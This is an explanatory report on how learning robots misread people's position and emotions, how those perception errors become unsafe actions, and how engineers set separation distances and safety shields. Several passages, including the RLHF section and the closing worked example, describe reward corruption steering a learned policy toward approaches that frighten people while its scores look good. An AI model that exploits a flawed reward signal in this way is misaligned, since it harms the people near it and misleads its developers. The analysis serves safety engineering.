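# Robots that learn by reinforcement and misread people: how perception errors become unsafe actions, and how safety is assured

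## How does a robot's behaviour come to depend on its reading of people?

Human-facing robots work close to people. They include arms that pass parts across an assembly bench, companions in care homes and humanoids that walk down a street. These robots have to adjust to whoever is next to them, unlike older industrial robots, which repeat one motion behind a fence and need no information about people. A human-facing robot's software therefore estimates where a person's body is, what the person is doing and, in some designs, what the person feels, and the robot's next movement depends on that estimate. In many research systems, a computer learns the rule that links the estimate to the movement through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score, rather than using a rule written by an engineer.

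A robot's estimates of people are often wrong. A robot that acts on a wrong estimate can hit someone, frighten them or leave them without help. The kind of harm depends a good deal on which part of the system uses the estimate.

### Three robots

*Learning human-to-robot handovers through 3D scene reconstruction* (2025) describes a robot arm that takes objects from a person's hand, using a camera mounted by the gripper. Software removes the background from each image and marks the pixels that belong to the hand and the object. A neural network then computes how the gripper should move and a score between 0 and 1 for whether the gripper is in position to grasp. The system treats the gripper as ready once the score passes a preset threshold. If the software marks a fingertip as part of the object, the arm has a wrong target right next to the person's skin.

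Researchers often test such arms in simulation first. HandoverSim, the benchmark used in *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025), counts a trial as a success when the robot takes the object without a collision and carries it to its destination without dropping it. The simulated hand replays recordings of real people, so it never flinches or pulls back in response to the robot.

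*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study of Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot with a screen on its chest, in a British care home. The robot ran for about an hour a day, mostly with one resident at a time. Sensing is difficult in care homes because walkers and hoists block the view in corridors, the light is uneven, and the sound of the television masks residents' speech.

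Humanoids have also begun to appear in public. CBS News' *Video shows humanoid AI robot roaming NYC streets* covers one among pedestrians in Manhattan. In Macau, on 5 March 2026, a woman of about seventy was standing on the pavement with her phone when she noticed a humanoid directly behind her. According to *Policija u Macau privela*, in the Croatian magazine Bug, the robot never touched her, but she felt so unwell from the stress that she asked to go to hospital, which she left early the next morning. Kalinga TV's *Humanoid robot escorted away by police in Macau after startling elderly woman* identifies the machine as a Unitree G1, a commercially available model. A man in his fifties was operating it, so the approach from behind was presumably his doing rather than the result of a learned rule.

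### Learning from reward

Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues used only simulation to train a robot companion for people with dementia (*Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance*, 2025). Their system is small enough to show every part of the method.

The *state* is the description of the situation on which the next step depends. Here it records, as yes or no, whether the person is forgetful, confused, angry or disengaged, which gives 16 possible states. The *actions* are what the robot can do, which is to stay silent, encourage, hint with a question, or give an instruction. After each step the learner receives a *reward*, a single number. Yuan and colleagues subtract 1 for each step on which the person is forgetful, confused or disengaged, and 5 for each step on which the person is angry. They add 50 when the person completes a part of the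 task, minus up to 5 if the robot had to help a lot, because they want the person to do as much as possible alone. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, in this case a table with 16 rows.

An action can pay off late, so the learner maximises the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Yuan and colleagues set it to 0.95, so 50 points ten steps away count as about 30 now. Their algorithm, Q-learning, estimates the discounted sum of future points for every action in every state and adjusts the estimate slightly after each step. In one version it picks a random action one time in ten to find out how good the alternatives are. After 180,000 simulated sessions, the learned policies collected about 140 points per session, against about 70 for random actions.

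The finished policy encourages the person whenever the state includes anger. Nobody programmed this rule. The robot learned it because anger carries the largest penalty in the reward and, in the simulator, always persists unless the robot offers encouragement, which lowers the chance of it persisting to 5%. The robot will therefore encourage an angry person only if the "angry" entry in the state is 1.

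A plain sum of rewards lets a policy trade safety against speed: if a collision costs 10 points and haste earns 12, haste wins. *Constrained reinforcement learning* keeps a separate account for safety. Each step has a reward r and a cost c, and the learner solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

where E stands for the average over many runs, s and a for state and action, and d for the permitted cost. The average matters. If c counts collisions and d is 0.01, a policy that collides in one session out of a hundred still satisfies the constraint. The limit also holds only for conditions like those of training. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, accordingly separate safe exploration, which reduces unsafe actions while the robot is still learning, from safe execution, which has to keep the finished policy within its limits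 after conditions change.

### What the policy receives

A simulator stores the true state in memory, but a robot in a home or factory has no direct access to it. The robot's policy acts on an *observation*, which is an estimate of the situation produced by its sensors and software. The difference between the true state and the observation is the observation error. Yuan and colleagues included this error in their simulation by using one language model to write out the behaviour of the person with dementia and another to fill in the four entries from that description. In one exchange, the simulated person asked what to do next because they were uncertain about the task, and the perception model recorded "forgetful".

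Most human-facing robots have several *perception modules*, each of which turns sensor data into one kind of estimate.

| Module | Output | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Body pose | Coordinates of wrists, elbows, head and other joints | The wrist is 10 cm from where the software places it |
| Activity recognition | A label such as "reaching for the part" | The person is in fact pulling the hand back |
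| Emotion recognition | A label such as "angry" or "calm" | A frightened person who keeps still gets the label "calm" |
| Scene recognition | The people and objects present, their positions, and which objects are hazardous | A person behind a trolley is absent from the list |

Each output usually comes with a *confidence score*, a number from 0 to 1. The score is a probability only if someone has calibrated it, so that labels with a score of 0.9 are correct nine times in ten.

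Designers use a threshold to turn scores into decisions. Any threshold produces both *misses*, where the system fails to register something that is there, and *false alarms*, where it registers something that is not. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but adds misses. For gestures in cluttered rooms, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds and a pose that stays stable for about a second, so that chance movements do not trigger the robot. This is sensible for a wave, but when a raised hand means "stop", a second is a long delay and a miss is far more harmful than a false alarm. False alarms can also reduce safety, because staff may switch off a system that adds to their workload, so the same chapter proposes counting false alarms per day.

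*Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Mehri Shervedani, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few direct measurements of how much of a robot's bad behaviour comes from perception. The team used reinforcement learning to train a policy for Baxter, a two-armed research robot that helped people find a hidden object by talking, pointing and opening drawers. Twelve healthy adults completed 75 trials. Speech recognition made serious errors on 6.4% of inputs, the module that classifies an utterance's purpose was wrong on 15.1%, and pointing detection was wrong on 13.6%. Given a correct input, the policy chose a suitable response about 97.8% of the time. The policy itself caused only seven (15.2%) of the robot's 46 unsuitable responses. Most of the rest came from perception errors or from the participants' own actions.

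The study was small, and its participants were not the older adults the robot is meant for. Speech recognition does worse on older voices in noisy homes, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note, so the real error rates are probably higher. Still, 96% of the trials ended with the object found. A person can repeat a request after a wrong answer, but may have no chance to correct the robot when their hand is in the path of its moving arm.

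### Where the estimate enters

A learning robot can use its estimate of a person as input to its policy, as part of the reward it learns from, or as input to a safety check.

An error in the policy's input causes a wrong action but does not change the policy. Suppose the person in the dementia simulation is forgetful and angry, and perception misses the anger. The robot then gives an instruction, as its table specifies for "forgetful only". In the simulator, an instruction usually clears forgetfulness but never anger, so the person stays angry until perception corrects the error and the robot goes back to encouraging. The risk from this kind of error depends on how long it lasts compared with the time in which the robot can do harm, which is minutes for a talking companion but may be a fraction of a second for a robot arm.

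An error in the reward changes the policy the robot learns. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies in which robots learned from people's reactions. The data ranged from on-screen ratings and spoken comments to camera footage and brain signals, and every system had to convert them into a reward score. Random noise in the score slows learning but tends to average out over many trials, whereas a consistent error does not average out. If the software scores people who freeze in fear as calm, every approach that makes people freeze earns the full reward, and training moves the policy towards such approaches. The robot will then behave badly even when it perceives people correctly, and the training curve will look fine because it plots the same mistaken score.

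Yuan and colleagues could use the simulator's record of the person's mood to compute the five-point penalty. A robot that kept learning in someone's home would have to rely on its own perception instead, so it would receive no penalty for anger it failed to detect.

Even the timing of a question can distort people's feedback. In a virtual-reality experiment, Coroiu and colleagues had a robot move near participants and compared ratings that the system requested with ratings that participants volunteered. The volunteered ratings more closely tracked how safe people felt. A robot trained on ratings requested at fixed moments may therefore learn from a less accurate record of people's fear than one trained on volunteered ratings.

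The remaining entry point is the safety shield, an independent layer that many designs add to check each proposed action and replace it if it looks dangerous. The shield needs a person's location to determine whether a movement endangers them. A false alarm makes the robot slow down or stop unnecessarily. A miss is worse than at the other two entry points, because the shield is meant to catch the policy's mistakes and there may be no further safeguard. If the policy and the shield share a camera, a single failure to detect someone defeats both. Yu (2026), in *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction*, suspects that even separate components may fail together, because people change their behaviour as they get used to a robot, and this could put the policy and the statistical margins around it out of date in the same session. Yu knows of no test of that prediction.

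### What counts as harm

The obvious danger is impact. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reported engineers' claim that the robot was functioning "as intended". If they are right, a robot can injure a child without any part failing. Zhang and colleagues count both the peak force at first contact and sustained pressure as dangers to people.

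Harm should include distress, because a definition that required physical contact would exclude the woman in Macau, who had no injury but spent the night in hospital. It should also include missed help, such as when a companion robot registers a confused resident as content and says nothing, or when a monitor misses a fall and doesn't call for help. If missed help didn't count, the safest robot would be one that never moves.

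Researchers measure some of these harms much more often than others. Several of the studies that Coroiu and colleagues reviewed recorded collisions or other safety-related actions, but only one measured perceived safety and only one measured trust. There is therefore much less evidence about people being frightened by robots than about people being hit by them, but we can infer little from this about how often each occurs.

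### Neighbouring methods, and where robots use reinforcement learning now

Much of what researchers know about misreading comes from robots that learned by methods other than reinforcement learning. In *imitation learning*, the robot copies recorded human choices and needs no reward. *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025) presents a mobile robot that learned from recorded collaborations to decide when and where a handover should happen, based on the user's upper-body movements. A *vision-language-action model* is a large network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language directly into movements, and it is typically trained on recordings pooled from many robots.

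Evidence from these systems carries over in part. If a detector misses a person behind a trolley, no policy that relies on the detector can take that person into account, however it was trained. Findings about inputs and safety checks are therefore useful for all three methods. Corrupted reward is a problem only for systems that learn from reward. Policies trained in different ways can also respond differently to a wrong input. Training by trial and error includes the consequences of the policy's own mistakes, at least in simulation, while training by copying mostly covers situations the demonstrators got into. Yu points out that copied policies tend to fail abruptly at the moment of contact, where a small error in position becomes a large error in force. For vision-language-action models, Zhang and colleagues see a shortage of training data on failed and nearly failed contacts.

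Reinforcement learning has spread widely in research but much less in daily use. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) surveys its application to robots that move among pedestrians. The studies in Coroiu and colleagues' review come from industry, care and disaster response, and most had fewer than 25 participants. *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework with interactive behaviors* (2023) found research on handovers from robot to human and from human to robot, but noted that some of the policies performed poorly with new positions.

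Yu ranks the approaches by how near they are to deployment. Robot arms that use learning only to tune how softly they yield to a person's push are the closest to industrial use. They need little more than a force reading and don't have to infer what the person wants. Systems that model the person as a partner with goals depend most on reading people correctly, but so far they exist mostly in simulations and small trials.

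## How does a wrong reading of a person become an unsafe action?

Suppose a worker reaches across a bench for a screw while a robot arm moves towards the same spot, and the software places the worker's wrist 10 cm from where it is. The software made this estimate from a sensor image. The policy must still choose an action and the motors must carry it out, and even then the arm may not touch the worker. The effect of the error can shrink or grow at each step.

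*A Survey of Methods for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (Lasota, Fong and Shah, 2017) sorts protective methods into control, motion planning, prediction and attention to psychological factors. Most of these require an estimate of the person's position. The exceptions are a permanent limit on the robot's speed or energy and a reaction to contact, which work even if the software has not detected anyone.

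### From sensor to contact

Many errors begin with a blocked view. If a cupboard hides a person from a camera, the camera still produces a normal image, and the software can't distinguish it from an image of an empty room unless it was designed to. *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues, 2012) describes a laser-scanner tracking system adapted to protect people near a robot, with an added function that monitors for blocked views. *OmniRobotHome* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses 48 cameras in a furnished room of 23 m², so that an object that blocks one view seldom blocks them all.

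Their software merges the views into a 3D position for each joint, gives less weight to views that disagree with the rest, and smooths the result over time, so a single bad image has little effect. But smoothing makes the estimated wrist position lag when the person's wrist suddenly changes direction. Cleaning the data can also remove a person from it. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, tested camera-based safety software on an industrial arm. Their depth camera sometimes returned false values close to zero, so the software ignores every reading below a minimum distance. A hand right in front of the lens would presumably be ignored too.

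A 10 cm error in the estimated position of a person's wrist matters little if the robot's path passes half a metre away. It matters a great deal if the path passes 5 cm away, or if the estimate decides between two very different actions, such as offering a part and withdrawing it.

A slow robot arm with good brakes leaves time for a later image to correct the mistake after the arm has started moving. A walking humanoid is harder to stop because it has to keep its balance. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a feasibility study, notes that the stopping time depends on the balancing policy and on where the robot is in its stride, so engineers can only plan for the longest time they have measured. The humanoid may also be walking towards the person, in which case the gap closes at the sum of their speeds.

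Once a robot touches someone, the remaining protection is a limit on force. Bricher and Müller set their robot arm to stop when the external torque on any joint exceeded 20 Nm. The arm also slowed down near people, to 100 mm/s if the closest body part was a hand and 50 mm/s if it was the head. This protection still depends partly on perception, because software that mistakes a head for a hand doubles the permitted speed. Some robots have no such protection. The humanoid in *Social Humanoid* (2026) has a low-level movement policy that does not regulate contact force, and its developers relied on staged testing and a dedicated operator who had to engage the robot before it would leave its standing pose.

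### Delay and missed frames

A robot always acts on where the person was a moment ago. Lee and colleagues measured this delay at 198 ms: 45 ms for images to reach memory, 20 ms to find the body in each image, 44 ms to wait for enough cameras, 21 ms to merge the views, 34 ms to forecast the person's movement, and 33 ms to check the predicted distance to the arm. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 28 cm by the time the arm receives the command to retreat. Much of the delay comes from waiting for the slowest of the 22 views that the software requires as protection against blocked views.

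In *speed and separation monitoring*, safety engineers convert delays into a distance between robot and person, because the robot has to stop before the person can reach it. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the usual industrial version is a light curtain around the workspace that stops the robot when someone crosses it. Marvel and Norcross's *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* describes versions in which an external observer system does the monitoring.

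The *protective separation distance* is the distance at which a robot must begin to stop so that it is still before a person can reach it. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that share space with people. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, describe how the 2025 edition of the main robot standard, ISO 10218, incorporates that specification. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the distance as a plain sum:

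S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person can move while the robot reacts and brakes, S_r is how far the robot moves while it reacts, and S_s is how far it moves while it brakes. C is how far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person is moving at 2.0 m/s and a robot is moving towards them at 1.0 m/s. The robot needs 0.1 s to react and 0.3 s to brake, and it travels 0.15 m while braking. The combined position uncertainty is 0.05 m and C is zero. If the camera, which delivers 25 images a second, misses the person in five images in a row, the reaction time increases by 0.2 s.

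| Contribution | No missed frames | Five missed frames |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement, S_h | 2.0 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.80 m | 2.0 × (0.3 + 0.3) = 1.20 m |
| Robot while reacting, S_r | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.30 m |
| Robot while braking, S_s | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion allowance, C | 0 m | 0 m |
| Position uncertainty, Z_d + Z_r | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| Protective separation distance, S_p | 1.10 m | 1.70 m |

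Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 30 cm to the distance needed, because the person and the robot are both moving. A robot that allows 1.10 m and misses five images just as the person reaches that distance will not stop in time. They collide about 0.37 s later, with the robot still moving at more than three quarters of its original speed. Designers can allow for the missed images by using 1.70 m from the start, or by making the robot slow down as soon as a tracked person vanishes from the data.

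The speed of 2.0 m/s is on the cautious side. Bricher and Müller explain that when a system doesn't measure the person's speed, the specification's default is 1.6 m/s for distances above half a metre and 2.0 m/s below that. At 1.6 m/s, the two totals are 0.94 m and 1.46 m.

Sensor delays vary greatly. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a minimum separation of 0.236 m for a robot with a reaction time of 4 ms and a stopping time of 100 ms, before adding the person's position uncertainty and the intrusion distance. This looks optimistic because it assumes the robot moves at 5 m/s but stops within 5 cm. An arm that brakes evenly from that speed in 100 ms travels 25 cm, which would raise the total to about 0.44 m.

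Camera systems are slower. Bricher and Müller measured the longest delay for four kinds of body-detection software, from image capture until the arm had slowed down. The fastest, which estimates the positions of joints, took up to 305 ms. The slowest, which assigns each pixel to a body part, took up to 812 ms, enough for a person to walk 1.3 m. It was also the most accurate, with a depth error of about 15 cm against 21 cm for the joint-based software, but a person could walk about 80 cm farther during its longer delay. Newer hardware helps. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) reports a median prediction time of 66 ms. For safety, however, the worst case matters more than this median or the 308 ms median that *Social Humanoid* reports for its fastest setting.

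Prediction can make up for delay. When Lee and colleagues added a second of delay, the rate at which their robot arm disrupted people's activities rose from 26.3% to 31.7%. Forecasting people's movements 1.5 s ahead cut that rate to 7.3%, while the share of retreats rose only from 15.5% to 17.3%. However, the forecasting model had learned from recordings of people in that same room, and disruption is much milder than injury.

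### Labels that flip

A robot arm might be set to retreat whenever the measured gap to a person falls below 20 cm. If the true gap stays at 21 cm and the measurement has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the measured gap will be below 20 cm in about 31% of the images. The command will then switch between "retreat" and "continue" several times a second, although nobody has moved.

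Lee and colleagues avoid this by using two thresholds. Their arm retreats when the predicted gap falls below 20 cm and resumes only after the gap has stayed above 30 cm for one second. An engineer can set these thresholds because they are numbers in a program. A policy learned by reinforcement has thresholds that nobody chose. They are easy to find in a small table like the one from the dementia simulation. In a neural network that takes in camera images, however, a boundary between two actions may lie anywhere, including between two images that look identical to a person.

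On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was not a robot trained by reinforcement, but Lasota and colleagues count self-driving cars as robots, and its computer kept a detailed log. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It changed how it classified her, first as a vehicle and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It tracked her until the crash but never predicted her path correctly.

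*Blind Spot*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the findings, explains that the system restarted its tracking each time it assigned a new label, which erased the object's position history. Speed is a change of position over time, so the system could not measure the speed of an object without that history. The car detected the pedestrian for more than five seconds but failed to recognize that she was walking into its lane. Keeping the position history when the label changed would have prevented much of this error, because a car needs to avoid anything moving into its path, whatever its label.

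### Errors that stay with one person

Two detectors that each miss people in 1% of images score the same on a test that reports only the average, but they can differ in how often they miss the same person several times in a row. If the first makes its mistakes at random, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. At 25 images a second, with somebody always in view, that would happen about once in 110,000 hours. If the second works perfectly for 99 people out of 100 and misses the hundredth in every image, the five missed frames of the worked example happen every time that person and the robot approach each other.

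Averaging measurements over time reduces random error but doesn't remove a consistent one. If a wrist measurement has a random error of 10 cm, the mean of 25 independent measurements has an error of about 2 cm. But if a loose sleeve makes the software always place the wrist 10 cm too far to the left, the mean is still 10 cm off.

A perception error often lasts as long as its cause. Bricher and Müller found that the detector they tested did not identify a human body at all in certain poses, and that their joint-based software had trouble with partly hidden limbs. If a worker stays in such a pose for an hour, that detector provides no protection for the whole hour. In the Tempe crash, the woman was crossing away from a crosswalk, and Fortune (2019) reported the NTSB's finding that the system's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. More images of her would not have helped much.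 A second sensor that works on a different principle can compensate for this kind of error, provided the two don't fail for the same people.

### Policies that have never met an error

A simulator can give a policy the exact position of every joint, which makes training fast and simple but also teaches the policy to rely on exact positions. If the reward favours speed and penalises only collisions, a path that passes 2 cm from a hand earns a higher reward than a slower one that passes at 20 cm, because the closer path never causes a collision in the simulator. With a depth error of 15 cm, like that of Bricher and Müller's most accurate software, a robot following that path could hit the hand.

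The policy was also never trained on uncertain readings, such as a person who disappears for five images or whose position jumps 30 cm sideways, so its training did not determine how it should respond to them. During training, slowing down to wait for a clearer image would only have reduced its reward.

*HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) simulates workspaces in which a robot arm manipulates objects near a moving person. A hand-programmed controller that received the person's exact pose and activity succeeded in 99% of trials, while a version without this information succeeded in 48%. The comparison does not measure how perception errors would affect a learned policy, because neither controller was learned and the second lacked information rather than receiving wrong information. It does indicate why results obtained with true positions are a poor guide to performance with cameras.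 Designers can add perception errors during training, up to the worst case within a chosen limit, though the resulting policy may be slower.

### Feedback between robot and person

A sensor error can affect how the robot moves around a person, and that movement also changes the next image. An arm reaching towards a hand can hide it from the camera. A camera mounted by the gripper, as in the handover system that reconstructs scenes in 3D, moves whenever the arm moves.

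A person's reaction to the robot can make the misreading worse. Suppose the software mistakes someone pulling their hand back for someone reaching out, and the robot arm follows the hand. The person leans away and raises both forearms, which hides their face and produces a pose that may be rare in the training data. The estimate then gets worse as the robot arm gets closer. If the camera is on the robot, stepping back can add to the error by increasing the person's distance from the camera. Bricher and Müller found depth errors of more than half a metre for some body parts at 6 m, compared with about 15 cm below 4 m.

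Feedback can also correct an error. A robot that slows down when its estimates become inconsistent gives the person time to move away and the camera time to collect clearer images. Whether feedback helps or harms depends largely on what the robot does when it is unsure.

A slower feedback loop also develops over days or weeks, as people and the robot adapt to each other. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* describes how this can mislead a robot that learns from people's preferences. The robot's score may rise because the person has got used to its habits, even though its behaviour has not improved. This mutual adaptation also weakens statistical guarantees.

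Tests in simulation can easily miss both loops. The people in *HARP-Bench* follow scripted events and don't continuously adapt to the robot, and the hands in HandoverSim replay recordings, so a policy that would frighten real people into unpredictable movements could still score well on either.

### Misses, false alarms and the cost of stopping

How readily should a robot stop? Let p be the probability that someone is in its path, M the cost of carrying on when someone is there, and F the cost of stopping when nobody is. Stopping is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

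p > F / (F + M)

If missing a person is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, the robot should stop whenever the probability that a person is present exceeds about 0.1%. This threshold works only if the software's confidence score is a calibrated probability.

A threshold that low produces many false alarms. At 25 images a second, one false alarm per thousand images causes 90 unnecessary stops an hour. Requiring three images in a row to agree before the robot stops removes nearly all random false alarms, but waiting for the two extra images takes 0.08 s, which adds 24 cm to the protective separation distance in the worked example.

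Uber's engineers had added a feature called "action suppression" to prevent extreme manoeuvres after false alarms, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. It delayed planned braking for one second while the system alerted the human operator, who had been looking down at her phone. The NTSB found that the system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, so the delay used up most of the remaining time. The car hit and killed a woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

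Lee and colleagues also built in a one-second wait, but their arm retreats immediately and waits before it resumes work, so a false alarm only interrupts the work for a second longer. Uber's system waited before taking protective action, which delayed its response when the alarm was true.

Stopping too often is itself a safety problem. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (Faroni, Spanò and colleagues, 2025) notes that traditional safety measures lengthen a robot's work cycle when people are often nearby. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* links lower efficiency to lower acceptance of robots that work with people. Factory workers, like care-home staff, may switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, leaving it unable to respond to real danger. Hartmann and colleagues report that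 the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 brings reasonably foreseeable misuse into the risk assessment, so designers of industrial robots can't dismiss this as the worker's fault. Engineers also remove safeguards. Uber had deactivated the car's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking during tests without fully replacing them, which the NTSB criticised as the loss of a layer of protection.

The safe response to a doubtful reading depends on what the robot is doing at that moment, because stopping can also cause harm. An arm that freezes while pressing someone's hand against the bench keeps pressing, and a humanoid that stops mid-stride may fall on the person it stopped to protect.

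Slowing down is often better than stopping because false alarms then waste less time. Bricher and Müller compared the options using an arm that tightened three screws while a person worked on the same engine block. With no sensor to detect people, the arm had to move slowly all the time and took 35.1 s. Slowing it only when a laser scanner detected someone nearby cut this to 27.0 s, and the best camera-based software cut it to 22.8 s. They tested one person on one task, and their system is not certified. An arm already limited to 100 mm/s near a person's hand also does far less harm when the software misplaces that hand by 10 cm.

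## What goes wrong when a robot misreads emotion?

A robot's estimate of a person's emotion is much harder to check than its estimate of their position. An engineer can check the position of a worker's wrist with a tape measure, but no instrument gives the true value of the worker's fear or irritation. A wrong emotion label can make a robot move too fast near someone who is frightened. If the reward also depends on that label, the robot can learn to do this every time.

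### An assembly robot guided by the worker's face and voice

A team at Montclair State University in New Jersey built a robot that uses one emotion label for both purposes. The robot, a Franka Emika Panda arm with seven joints, hands over parts as a person assembles a birdhouse and asks for each part aloud. A webcam and a microphone feed a recogniser that outputs one of seven labels: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, neutral, sadness or surprise.

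That label is the policy's entire state, so the policy has no information about how close the person's hand is or whether the last part was the right one. The policy consists of two layers of tables, in which the upper layer selects what to adjust and the lower layer selects the setting.

| What to adjust | Possible settings |
|---|---|
| Movement speed | Stop, slow, default |
| Drop-off distance | Close, middle, far |
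| Reaction time | No delay, slight delay, heavy delay |
| Success rate | Correct tool, incorrect tool |

The last row means the robot can choose to fetch the wrong tool. The team does not explain why they included this option, but presumably it is there so that the robot can learn to avoid it. The robot can learn this only if the person reacts badly and the software recognises the reaction.

Each table entry is an estimate of future reward, as in the dementia companion. After every action the robot adjusts the entry it has just used:

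Q[s, a] ← Q[s, a] + α(r + γQ[s′, a′] − Q[s, a])

Here, s is the current emotion label, a is the chosen setting, r is the reward, and s′ and a′ are the next label and action. The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the entry, and γ discounts future reward. With α = 0.1 and every entry at zero, a reward of 1 raises the entry to 0.1. The reward is positive, zero or negative depending on the person's recognised emotion, because the team wanted more neutral and happy labels and fewer negative ones. The upper layer receives the same reward multiplied by a weight that shrinks as the robot repeats one type of adjustment, so that the layer does not always choose that type.

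The robot also explores by sometimes picking an action at random, so a frightened person may get default speed or the wrong tool by chance. (The published formula has the comparison reversed, which would make random actions more frequent as their intended probability fell. This is probably a misprint.)

Before the robot worked with anyone, the team trained its tables on randomly generated emotions until the average reward settled between 0.3 and 0.4. This kept the robot from starting with tables full of zeros. The random emotions presumably did not depend on what the robot had just done, so this stage could not teach it how people react to a fast arm or a wrong tool. Any preferences it acquired must have come from the values the designers gave to each pair of emotion and action.

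The robot then kept learning from each participant and saved a personal set of tables after about 15 minutes and again after about 30. The published tables differ between people. For two participants, the entries for drop-off distance and success rate were slightly higher when the label was "fear". The team interprets such differences as personal preferences, but they could also arise because the recogniser misreads some faces more often than others. The tables alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

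### What a comfort rating cannot show

Twenty people took part, of whom thirteen were aged 18 to 22 and only two were over 60. They rated the system's safety at 4.921 out of 5, the highest average on the questionnaire, and their comfort at 4.816. (The safety ratings add up to 93.5, which gives 4.921 only when divided by 19. Divided by 20, the average would be 4.675.)

The team did not feed the robot false emotion labels to see how the arm behaved, or compare the recogniser's output with participants' own reports of how they felt. It also ran no comparison session with the emotional adjustments switched off, so participants might have rated an arm that ignored emotion just as highly. When asked whether they had been aware of the robot trying to improve their mood, participants gave an average rating of only 3.763.

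A rating also gives little information about rare events. Even if none of the 20 participants experienced a dangerous movement, the true rate could be as high as about 14% of sessions, at the 95% confidence level. And participants cannot know that the arm would have moved at full speed if the software had misread their face.

Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, treat physical safety and the feeling of safety as separate quantities. They score a robot's approach from 0 (least safe) to 1 with

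S = ((d − d_stop − 0.46) / (3.7 − 0.46))^ρ

where d is the distance in metres between person and robot and d_stop is the robot's stopping distance. The exponent ρ varies from person to person. If the robot is 2 m away and its stopping distance is negligible, the score is 0.48 for someone with ρ = 1. It is 0.23 for a more cautious person with ρ = 2 and 0.69 for a relaxed one with ρ = 0.5, although the distance is the same for all three.

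The team estimated ρ from the answers of 61 people in a simulated rescue. About half lay on a platform that the robot transported, and the others stood by and watched. The two roles led to different perceptions of safety. The people being transported felt less safe with repeated exposure, although the robot followed the same route at the same set speeds. If feelings can change while the physical risk stays the same, a high comfort score is weak evidence that the risk is low.

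### When the software misses fear

In a simplified example, a robot arm slows down only when its emotion recogniser outputs "fear" and otherwise moves at full speed. If a person is frightened throughout and the recogniser outputs "fear" 60% of the time, "surprise" 25% and "neutral" 15%, the arm runs at full speed next to them 40% of the time.

The policy responds correctly to the labels it receives, so more training on the same labels will not help. Designers could make "surprise" trigger slow motion too, which would cut the figure to 15% but also slow the arm for people who are only surprised. They could also use the recogniser's scores instead of just the top label. The rule for stopping applies here too. If missing fear is nine times as bad as slowing down unnecessarily, the arm should slow when the probability of fear exceeds 10%. But some recognisers' scores are poorly calibrated for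 older people.

How serious the error is depends on how the designers chose the arm's full speed. If that speed is safe near anyone, whatever they feel, failing to recognize an emotion only makes the person less comfortable. But if the designers allowed a higher speed because they expected the emotion software to slow the arm when necessary, the same error can contribute to an injury, especially as frightened people may move suddenly.

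A sensible rule would let an emotion label make a robot more cautious than its normal limits require, but never less cautious. The Montclair arm partly follows this rule. Its "default" speed is the fastest of three, so a label can't speed it up, but a label can bring the drop-off point closer to the person.

### When the reward contains the error

Now suppose the arm learns which speed to use. It receives +1 for a handover in which the software detects no fear and −1 for one in which it does. People actually feel fear in 10% of slow handovers and 30% of fast ones. The software misses 40% of real fear at either speed, but it wrongly detects fear in 20% of calm slow handovers and only 2% of calm fast ones.

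| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward with perfect detection | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 |
| Real fear detected | 0.10 × 0.60 = 6% | 0.30 × 0.60 = 18% |
| False alarms | 0.90 × 0.20 = 18% | 0.70 × 0.02 = 1.4% |
| All handovers with detected fear | 24% | 19.4% |
| Average reward the robot receives | 0.76 − 0.24 = 0.52 | 0.806 − 0.194 = 0.612 |

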